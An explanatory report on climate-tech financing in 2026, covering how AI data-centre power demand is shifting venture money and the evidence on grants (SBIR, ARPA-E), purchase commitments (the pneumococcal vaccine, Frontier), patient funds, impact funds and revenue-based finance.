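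Fervo doesn't depend entirely on the AI boom. In 2024 it agreed to sell 320 megawatts to Southern California Edison, a utility. In *How AI Split Climate Tech in Two* (2026), Heatmap's Katie Brigham asked Gabriel Kra, co-founder of the climate investor Prelude Ventures, whether the two listings mainly reflected technology giants' desperation for power. Kra joked that she was asking whether listings reflect the economy, and said those companies were causing the biggest change in electricity demand in about a century.

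This demand could fall, however. BloombergNEF has raised its forecast of US data-centre power demand in 2035 by 83% since December, to 194 gigawatts, according to ImpactAlpha's *AI power demand revives climate tech funding* (2026). A forecast that can nearly double in months could also drop quickly. Currence found that spending on data centres was rising because components cost more, while demand for computing was not growing any faster. Many of the new investors usually invest in other fields, and one person interviewed for McDonnell's *Data centers drive a surge in climate tech funding* (2026) called them "tourists". If AI spending slows, companies building nuclear reactors could lose customers and investors at the same time, with their plants half finished.

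### Mantel and the price of carbon

Mantel, a startup in Cambridge, Massachusetts, wants to capture carbon dioxide from factories and power plants. Its molten salts absorb the gas at high temperature, so heat that most capture systems waste can be used to make steam. Industrial emissions are a large part of the climate problem, and cement makers have few other ways to cut theirs, because the chemical process of making cement releases carbon dioxide even when the kiln runs on clean energy.

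In the last week of August 2026, Mantel raised $18 million in a Series A, and Emerald AI, whose software lets data centres adjust their power use to suit the grid, raised $150 million in its own (CTVC, *How founders are raising in 2026*, 2026). Emerald AI had raised $52.7 million in its seed round that February, nearly three times Mantel's Series A. Software companies can also grow faster than makers of industrial equipment such as Mantel, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data centres.

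The difficulty Mantel faces is clearer in the case of Heidelberg Materials, one of the world's largest cement makers, which put on hold a $979 million project to capture a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year at its Edmonton plant in Canada. The company said that Canadian carbon credits, at about $32 a tonne, were too cheap to justify the project.

At $32 a tonne, the project would earn $32 million a year and take about 30 years to recover its $979 million cost, even if running it were free. If Heidelberg had to repay that sum over 20 years at 8% interest, it would need about $100 a tonne before any subsidy, and a technology that halved the cost would still need $50. Making a tonne of cement typically releases around two-thirds of a tonne of carbon dioxide, so capture at $100 would add about $65 to a product that sells for roughly $150 in the United States. A builder gets nothing extra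 from cleaner cement, whereas the data centre could come out ahead even after paying more for clean power.

With $18 million, Mantel can still improve its equipment and perhaps find customers where the carbon price is higher. With $150 million it could build a larger plant sooner, but that wouldn't give cement works in Edmonton any more reason to buy from it.

### Which startups are short of money

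The second reading of the boom is that companies like Mantel struggle to raise money because they have nothing to sell to data centres. The News International's *6 climate tech startups win funding as AI draws investors* (2026) describes hardware and materials startups in Washington state that are waiting longer for investment, six of which turned to charitable money. Currence's figures show that worldwide investment was uneven in the first half of 2026.

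| Type of company | Change in funding from the first half of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Buildings, including data centres | up more than 800% |
| Transport | up 52% |
| Monitoring and managing climate risk | up 6% |
| Low-carbon fuels | down 56% |
| Carbon capture, removal and credits | down 61% |

Net Zero Insights also found that equity investment in carbon removal companies had nearly halved, so the fall is unlikely to result from one company's way of counting. There is no equally clear figure for farming, but MacDonagh and Allaway list land use among the weak fields of early 2026. As an indication of scale, in one week in July Hippo Harvest, which uses robots to grow food indoors, raised $30 million in a Series C, while Proxima Fusion raised $470 million in a Series A.

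Materials startups did better than this interpretation predicts. According to MacDonagh and Allaway, industrial technology deals rose from 64 in the last quarter of 2025 to 89 in the first quarter of 2026, and carbon technology deals rose from 39 to 50. The largest deal they recorded that quarter was a $1.5 billion round for Low Carbon Materials, a British maker of concrete additives. That round seems to refute the idea that investors ignore materials.

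The size of that round is hard to reconcile with other data, though. PitchBook reports that three European climate companies raised a total of $3.7 billion in the first quarter, while Tech.eu's *Cleantech* (2026) puts all European cleantech funding at about €2 billion for the first half of the year. PitchBook's totals can include loans, and a $1.2 billion Series A for Cloover, a German home-energy company, appears to have been mostly debt. The rise in the number of deals is therefore better evidence than the size of the rounds, but it covers only one quarter.

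The founders of these companies mostly agree that there is a divide. CTVC and the nonprofit investor Elemental Impact surveyed more than 100 climate founders in 2026. Overall, 43% said that raising money for projects had become harder over the past year, and 32% said it had become easier. In nuclear power 83% said it was easier, and in carbon removal 64% said it was harder. These groups may be tiny, since five founders out of six would make 83%, but the pattern matches the funding totals.

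None of this shows that AI caused the shortage. Currence blames the fall in low-carbon fuels on the end of American subsidies and on European buyers, who are waiting for policy reviews in 2027. Few customers are required to buy carbon removal. Amazon recently bought two million tonnes of credits from tree planting for about $40 million, or $20 a tonne, while removing a tonne with machines costs around $500. Carbon pricing was the most common top policy priority among founders in the survey, chosen by 30%. Most founders in the survey also said the capital on offer had the wrong structure for their business, so policy was not their only concern.

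### Climate funds run out

AI could still be hurting these startups through the funds that specialise in them. Rozmaryn cites PitchBook figures showing that climate funds are on course to raise less than $1 billion in 2026, their worst year since 2015, compared with more than $10 billion in 2021. Rozmaryn considers the decline good news, because general investors, large companies and the stock market now back the best technologies without needing a climate label. Of the companies backed by Earthshot Ventures, a climate fund, 90% also have general technology investors.

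That is a fair description of Fervo, but general investors have been less interested in capturing carbon from cement works. The effect will also take time to appear. If funds raised in 2021 spread their $10 billion over the usual five years, they were investing roughly $2 billion a year until about now. Funds raised in 2026 would invest less than $200 million a year. Even $2 billion is only 5% of Currence's total for 2025, but an early investor who understands the chemistry may persuade others to join.

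A few specialists can still raise money. In November 2026 Just Climate closed a $540 million fund for "natural climate solutions", backed by Microsoft and CalSTRS, the pension fund of California's teachers (Didymus, 2026, *Just Climate raises $540m in debut natural climate solutions fundraise*). The fund was more than half as large as the total PitchBook expected for the whole year, so a single fund can change how much money is available for farming and forestry. The total may also depend on which funds count as venture capital.

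### How small a part venture capital plays

Most spending on clean technology does not involve startups. Rhodium Group's *Clean Investment Monitor* (2026) first estimated US clean investment, which includes factories, power plants and household purchases, at $75 billion in the second quarter of 2026. Clean Investment Monitor's *US Q3 2026 Update* (2026) puts the third quarter at $59 billion, down 3%, which implies that Rhodium has since cut its second-quarter estimate to about $61 billion. Most of that revision was to household spending, especially on home solar panels and batteries.

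American climate startups sold about $6.5 billion of shares in the second quarter, judging by Net Zero Insights' later growth rate. That is about a tenth of the revised $61 billion, though the two sums overlap because startups spend some of what they raise on factories and equipment. Worldwide, Currence's $40.5 billion is only about 2% of the nearly $2 trillion of clean investment in 2025 reported in Sustainability Online's *Global investment in clean technologies fell 17%* (2026).

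American households spent $17 billion on electric and plug-in cars in the third quarter of 2026, and developers spent $18 billion on large solar farms and batteries, which use technology cheap enough for banks to finance. Venture capital matters more than its share of spending suggests when it pays for a first attempt, as it did at Fervo, but a new kind of power plant cuts few emissions until other investors build hundreds more.

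The complaint that venture investors neglect heavy industry could also be made of utilities, manufacturers and banks. They don't rely on a few huge winners for their returns, yet only about $1 billion of the $59 billion went to cutting industrial emissions, including about $90 million for carbon capture and similar projects. The $1 billion was 8% more than a year earlier and the second-highest quarterly total on record, so AI had not drawn this money away. But companies announced only $300 million of new industrial projects in the quarter, roughly 90% less than a year before.

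## Public grants, purchase commitments and impact funds

Mantel, the carbon-capture startup, would benefit from investors who don't need a billion-dollar winner and from customers who will pay for captured carbon. Governments, charities and large companies have tried to provide one or the other for many kinds of startup. Some give grants, some promise to buy a product before anyone makes it, and some run venture funds on unusual terms. The best evidence is on small early grants, partly because the US Energy Department chose recipients in a way that economists could study.

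### Just above and just below the cut-off

The Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) programme is the largest American grant programme for young technology companies. Congress created it in 1982, and it paid out about $2.5 billion in 2017. A company first applies for a Phase 1 grant, worth up to $150,000 in 2013, to show within about nine months that its idea works. Winners can then apply for a Phase 2 grant of up to $1 million to build something larger. The government takes no shares and asks for no repayment, though applying can occupy one or two employees for two months.

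Comparing winners with losers would exaggerate the effect of the grants, because officials try to choose the best companies. The economist Sabrina Howell obtained the department's confidential rankings. In each competition, officials rank the applicants, about ten on average, without knowing how many will win. A separate office then sets the number of grants, usually one or two. The lowest-ranked winner and the highest-ranked loser are therefore much alike, and which of them gets the money is close to chance. Comparing companies just above and below the cutoff, as Howell did, is called a regression discontinuity design.

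Howell (2014), in *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation*, found that a Phase 1 grant raised a company's chance of later getting venture capital from 10% to 19%, usually within two years, and its chance of earning any revenue from 52% to 63%. The published version, *Financing Innovation* (2017), also reports that the grant roughly doubled the chance of venture funding. At the 2014 rates, a hundred grants of $150,000 cost $15 million and lead to nine more companies getting venture capital, or about $1.7 million for each additional company.

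The grant probably did not work as a government seal of approval. The officials' rankings did not predict which companies would do well, much as venture partners' scores did not, so investors had little reason to treat an award as a sign of quality. If the cash had helped regardless of how companies spent it, the larger Phase 2 grants should have attracted more investment. Howell found that their effect on venture funding was tiny or negative, though the estimate was imprecise.

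The remaining explanation is that Phase 1 money pays for a prototype that investors can judge. Oscilla Power, a Seattle company that generates electricity from ocean waves, won its first grant in May 2011 and used it for engineering and testing. Its chief executive told Howell that this work helped the company raise $1.6 million in venture capital that November.

The grants also helped most where money was likely to be scarce. The effect was larger for young companies, for solar and wind than for coal and gas, and in years when venture investors did fewer deals. This is strong evidence that some sound companies lacked money at the very start. It is compatible with van den Heuvel and Popp's finding that investors were not passing up good clean-energy companies. That study covered Series A rounds, by which time a startup usually has something to show.

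Phase 2 grants had some effect, although summaries of this research often say they had none. Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy’s Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy and Fossil Energy SBIR Programs*, counted patents weighted by how often later inventors cited them.

| Effect on the company | Phase 1 (up to $150,000) | Phase 2 (up to $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Citation-weighted patents | up about 250% | roughly doubled |
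| Employees | up 19% | no clear effect |
| Revenue | up 15% | no clear effect |
| Average wages | up 11% | no clear effect |

Phase 2 still looks like poor value beside Phase 1, since it costs nearly seven times as much. The comparison may even overstate Phase 2's benefits, because each competition had too few Phase 2 applicants for Howell to use the cut-off, so she compared winners with losers. On the other hand, just over half of the companies that had raised venture capital after Phase 1 never applied for Phase 2, so some of the strongest companies were missing.

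Each previous award also cut the effect of a Phase 1 grant on a company's patents by about 20%. Seven companies had applied more than 50 times each. Howell concluded that the department should give more of the small grants and favour newcomers. She did not measure whether the programme increased total venture investment in energy, or whether the winners' products benefited the public.

### ARPA-E and larger public awards

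The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy (ARPA-E) takes a more active approach. Its staff choose technical problems that other funders neglect, supervise the projects, and can stop those going badly. In *Patenting and business outcomes for cleantech startups funded by ARPA-E*, Goldstein, Doblinger and colleagues (2020) followed 25 startups that won awards in 2010, the agency's first year of funding, and compared them with more than 1,200 other young cleantech companies.

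The 25 startups filed patents at about twice the rate of similar companies (plausible range 1.5 to 3.2 times), but they were no more likely to survive, go public or be acquired. About 52% raised venture capital after 2010, compared with 40% of other cleantech startups. That gap could be due to chance after accounting for the companies' earlier performance.

The winners look much better when compared with applicants that ARPA-E turned down. The rejected companies raised venture money at about a tenth of the rate of other cleantech startups, even though the agency had singled them out as promising. Perhaps ARPA-E attracts companies with unusually risky plans, and its money lifted the winners to the average. Or its staff may have picked the stronger companies. Before 2010, 56% of the winners had raised venture capital, compared with 18% of the rejected applicants. The researchers controlled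 for that difference, but not for anything about the companies that only the agency's staff could see.

Goldstein and colleagues also found that companies with SBIR grants patented at about half the rate of other cleantech startups. This does not necessarily contradict Howell, who compared grant winners with companies that had nearly won the same grant. Companies that apply for SBIR grants may patent less than typical cleantech startups, even if winning a grant leads them to patent more than they otherwise would.

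Van den Heuvel and Popp studied all kinds of public funding for clean energy and electric vehicle startups. Startups that received public money within two years of launch were 21 percentage points more likely to raise a Series A, compared with 11 points for similar amounts of private seed money. Among startups that raised a Series A, those with early public money were no more likely to reach an exit. Howell's finding that Phase 1 winners had more exits is compatible with this, because more of those winners raised a Series A.

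Governments give companies an average of $15.4 million after the Series A, compared with $0.7 million before it. Companies that received this later public money were about 19 percentage points more likely to reach an exit than companies that raised nothing more, and about as likely as those that raised more venture capital. The effect of the public money would therefore be about 19 points if no private investor would have funded these companies instead, and roughly zero if one would have. The samples are small, and the 19-point difference is only weakly distinguishable from chance. Private investors also did badly in this field, so matching their exit rate is a modest result.

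### The programmes in 2026

Congress let the SBIR programme lapse and did not renew it until March 2026. Corbeels (2026) reports in *SBA Innovation Office Faces June 2026 Budget Hearing* that the gap lasted six months and held up $1.2 billion in awards from the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research. By June the Air Force's research laboratory was awarding contracts again, as Host (2026) reports in *What SBIR/STTR Reauthorization Means for AFRL Contracts*. Companies that rely on public money evidently face a financing risk too. A company that had finished Phase 1 in October 2025 could have had excellent results and still found no Phase 2 to apply for.

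ARPA-E has also survived. MATR's *US companies are on the cusp of big climate solutions* (2026) puts the agency's grants at $4 billion over 15 years and reports that President Trump's policies have slowed the clean-technology field it was meant to help. An agency can keep funding prototypes while the government removes the reasons to buy the resulting products.

The US government has begun to look at financing energy hardware after the prototype stage, and in August 2026 the Energy Department and the Small Business Administration signed an agreement on it. Granted's *DOE Just Signed the Back Half of Its Innovation Ladder* (2026), written for grant applicants, describes the typical company as having a working reactor or membrane and needing $30 million to build it at a scale customers will buy. The new money is not a grant, so these companies will presumably have to show investors or lenders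 a return. The agreement is too recent to have results.

### Promising to buy a vaccine

A grant funds work whether or not it succeeds, while a purchase commitment pays only for a successful product. A well-funded buyer promises to pay a set price for a product that meets a set standard, and companies decide whether the promise justifies the investment. England's antibiotic subscriptions use the same idea but pay a yearly fee instead of a price per dose.

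The best-known purchase commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis and was killing hundreds of thousands of young children a year. Vaccine makers had little reason to build factories for countries that could pay only a few dollars a dose, when the same vaccine sold for around $100 in the United States. In 2009 Britain, Canada, Italy, Norway, Russia and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion to encourage manufacturers to supply those countries.

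A company that joined had to supply an agreed number of doses every year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. The donors added another $3.50 to each of its early doses until its share of the $1.5 billion ran out. That share was proportional to the supply it promised, with 200 million doses a year earning the whole fund. Pfizer and GSK each began by promising 30 million doses a year, which earned each of them 15% of the fund, or $225 million.

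At $3.50 a dose, the extra $225 million covers about 64 million doses. Each company therefore expected $7 a dose for roughly the first fifth of its 300 million doses and $3.50 for the rest, a total of $1.275 billion, or $4.25 a dose on average. The extra payments came early, when the company had just paid for new production lines, and poor countries got a low price for years afterwards.

The economists Michael Kremer, Jonathan Levin and Christopher Snyder reviewed the results in 2020. By then more than 150 million children had received the pneumococcal vaccine, which had saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Some of those children would have received it without the purchase commitment, so the economists compared it with a vaccine that had no such commitment, the one against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea. In the poorer countries, use of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world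 average almost five years sooner than use of the rotavirus vaccine did. The comparison covers only two vaccines, but the difference is large.

The charity Médecins Sans Frontières objected that donors were subsidising two companies that already made large profits from the vaccine in rich countries. Both vaccines were nearly finished in 2009, so the commitment paid for factories and low prices more than for invention. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, arrived about a decade later and was cheaper. This case does not show what a commitment would do for a product that nobody yet knows how to make, such as a highly effective vaccine against tuberculosis in adults. A company would have to spend years on research before earning anything, and a startup would need investors willing to fund that research on the promise of future purchases.

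### Promising to buy carbon removal

In 2022 Stripe, Alphabet, Meta, Shopify and McKinsey applied the idea to climate change by launching Frontier, which promised to spend $925 million by 2030 on removing carbon dioxide from the air and storing it permanently. Frontier pays some very young companies in advance, much like a grant, and signs contracts with more developed ones to pay on delivery. In the first of those contracts, Charm Industrial, which turns plant waste into oil and pumps it underground, agreed to remove 112,000 tonnes by 2030 for $53 million, or about $470 a tonne.

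A contract like this gives a startup something to show a lender. But by the end of 2024, suppliers had delivered well under a tenth of the permanent carbon removal that Frontier and other buyers had ordered, according to CDR.fyi, a website that tracks the market. Delivery is slow partly by design, because Frontier's contracts run to 2030 and it wanted companies that still had plants to build. Frontier pays on delivery, so it loses little if a supplier fails.

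The more serious weakness is that there may be too few buyers when the money runs out. The vaccine makers could go on selling at $3.50 because that covered the cost of an extra dose, and an international fund kept buying. Carbon removal costs hundreds of dollars a tonne, and few customers have to buy it. If Frontier pays an average of $300 a tonne, its $925 million will buy about three million tonnes, which the world emits from fossil fuels in roughly three-quarters of an hour. That could be good value if it brings the price down to the $100 a tonne that Frontier hopes for. Even at that price, a company would need governments to require removal or pay for it. Investors seem to doubt that governments will, since funding for carbon removal has fallen steeply in 2026 while Frontier's promise is still in force.

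Smaller buyers also make advance purchases. Terraset, a Colorado nonprofit, committed more than $2 million to three young climate companies in October 2026, partly through advance purchases, according to Climate Solutions News' *Terraset Commits $2m to Help Carbon Removal Start-Ups Raise More Capital* (2026). Purchases of that size help mainly by paying for a demonstration, as a Phase 1 grant does.

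### Funds that can wait

Lerner and Nanda suggest changing the standard ten-year contract between venture funds and their investors. Bill Gates and other wealthy investors had already tried this with Breakthrough Energy Ventures, a 20-year fund started in 2016 with over $1 billion. It looks for technologies that could each cut emissions by at least 500 million tonnes a year, about 1% of the world total.

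A longer wait lowers an investment's annual return. One that returns ten times its cost earns 26% a year if that takes ten years and 17% if it takes fifteen. A manager who charged the usual 2% a year for 20 years would also take 40% of the fund in fees, leaving 60% to invest. Gates and his fellow investors could accept a long wait because they were investing their own fortunes and cared about the climate as well as the return. A pension fund invests other people's retirement savings, so it is less free to do the same.

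By the mid-2020s Breakthrough Energy Ventures had raised further funds and backed more than a hundred companies, including Fervo. Its best-known exits, the stock market listings of the battery maker QuantumScape in 2020 and Fervo in 2026, took less time than its 20-year fund allows. The slower companies that justify such a long fund are still unfinished, so nobody yet knows whether the long horizon was worthwhile. In 2025 Gates's wider organisation, Breakthrough Energy, cut most of its public policy staff, though the venture fund continued. If weak demand held these companies back, the policy team may have been more valuable than the fund.

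### Charitable money that can come back

Some charities use recoverable grants, which a company repays only if it does well. In October 2026 the nonprofit VertueLab gave them to six climate startups in Washington state, chosen from nearly 40 applicants. Three received $100,000 each, including Airbuild, which uses microalgae to turn wastewater treatment plants into fertiliser producers. The other three received $25,000 each, including Emerald Battery Labs, which makes sodium-ion batteries.

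The money came from donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that donors pay into and then recommend grants from. If an investment pays off, the proceeds go back to the donor's fund or to another nonprofit, according to The News International, and can then support another startup. Because the donor has permanently given the money away, a total loss is no worse than an ordinary grant, and there is no need for an exit by year ten.

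The six awards were small, though, totalling $375,000, as much as two and a half Phase 1 grants. The organisers had hoped for matching money from the state but decided that raising it would take too long. Allison Arnold, who helped run the scheme, said that "money is what has been missing in our corner of the country". Howell's results support this for companies that still need a prototype, but they are not evidence that $100,000 would get a factory built.

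### What investors give up, and what they get for it

Impact funds aim for a social or environmental benefit as well as a profit, and most of them otherwise work like ordinary venture funds. In a 2021 study, Brad Barber, Adair Morse and Ayako Yasuda found that impact funds earned 4.7 percentage points a year less than comparable venture funds. Some of that gap could be bad luck or bad management, so the researchers also looked at which funds investors chose when others were on offer. They estimated that investors were knowingly willing to give up 2.5 to 3.7 points a year.

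Over ten years, $100 million grows to $259 million at 10% a year and to $197 million at 7%, so an investor who accepts the lower rate ends with about a quarter less. Development organisations, foundations and public pension funds were among the most willing to give up returns for public benefit, and investors bound by the 1974 pension law were among the least. The Labor Department relaxed that law's "prudent man" rule in 1979. The relaxed rule lets a private pension fund take risks in pursuit of a higher return, but gives it little room to accept a lower one for the public's sake.

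An impact fund adds something only if the company it backs would otherwise have had less money, paid more for it, or behaved differently. A lower return doesn't prove that the fund did any good. If it buys shares in a startup that ordinary investors would have funded on the same terms, the world gains nothing, however useful the product. In a 2023 working paper, Shawn Cole, Josh Lerner and three colleagues found that impact investors put more money into poorer areas and new industries, and tolerated more risk and longer waits. The researchers found only limited evidence that impact investors funded companies that ordinary investors would have refused.

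Funds often also cite as proof the amount of outside money that followed their own. VertueLab says that it has invested more than $9.5 million and that its companies have since raised more than $600 million, or over $60 for each dollar. *Emerging Climatetech*, from the Massachusetts state agency MassCEC, puts the figure for the agency's own programme at $4.56. The gap probably has more to do with what each one counts than with which does more good. In Howell's study, 19 of every 100 grant winners went on to raise venture capital, and ten of those would have done so without the grant. A programme that took credit for all 19 would have made its effect look about twice as large as it was.

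To measure its effect, an impact fund could copy the Energy Department by ranking its applicants and letting someone else set the number of investments, then follow the companies that narrowly missed out. Few funds are large enough to get a clear answer this way, but several could pool their records.

### Sharing revenue instead of selling the company

Revenue-based finance partly answers Catherine Bracy's complaint that some companies are too risky for a bank and too modest for a venture fund. The investor receives a fixed percentage of the company's sales until the payments reach an agreed total. Payments fall when sales fall, and the founders keep their shares and don't have to sell the company to repay the investor.

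Suppose a business like LocalData has sales of $1 million a year, growing 20% annually, and an investor puts in $500,000 in return for 6% of sales until the company has paid back $1 million. The company pays $60,000 in the first year, $124,000 in the fifth and $215,000 in the eighth, and finishes paying early in the ninth. The investor earns about 14.5% a year. Doubling the money is a normal result for this kind of investment, but it would be disastrous for a venture fund if its best company returned only that much.

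The weakness is that no winner makes up for the failures. If one in four of these companies fails before paying anything, the return across all of them drops to 8% a year, before the manager's fees. If half fail, the investors only get their money back. Revenue-based finance suits companies that already have customers and steady margins. It does not work for a drug developer or a battery startup with nothing to sell.

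Other agreements fall between a loan and shares. For example, an investor can buy shares that the founders have the right to buy back at a set price, or take a percentage of sales now and keep a small stake in case the company grows unexpectedly. Indie VC, the fund that Bracy admires, combined these features. It stopped making new investments in 2021 because its limited partners would not back the approach at a larger scale. So founders of modest companies may have been willing to accept such agreements, but too few investors may have wanted modest returns. It is hard to blame venture capital for that, because a pension fund that wants 8% a year can get something close to it from listed shares, which it can sell at any time.

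### Which obstacle each tool removes

| Tool | Missing money | Missing customers | Missing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small early grant | yes, for a prototype | no | no |
| Large later grant | yes, if private investors have refused | no | a few years |
| Purchase commitment | indirectly, if lenders trust the buyer | yes, until the promised sum runs out | no |
| Twenty-year fund | yes | no | yes |
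| Recoverable grant | yes, in small amounts | no | yes |
| Impact fund with a ten-year life | only if ordinary funds would have refused | no | no |
| Revenue-based finance | yes, for companies with sales | no | yes, since no exit is needed |

Of the three tools, only purchase commitments bring in customers, but they help a startup with no money the least, because payment comes at the end. A company with a promising idea for cheap cement might need a Phase 1 grant to test it, a patient investor to pay for the pilot plant, and a guaranteed buyer before anyone would lend it money for a full-sized plant. Without that buyer, the earlier support would mostly delay the company's failure.

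Grants and purchase commitments also divide the risk differently. When a grant-funded company fails, the taxpayer has already spent the money, but when a company fails to deliver on a purchase commitment, the buyer has usually spent nothing and the company's investors bear the loss. Governments should like that arrangement, but investors have to believe that the buyer will still pay in eight or ten years, after several elections. To address this, donors to the pneumococcal vaccine commitment had the World Bank back their pledges, so manufacturers would be paid on time even if a government paid late.
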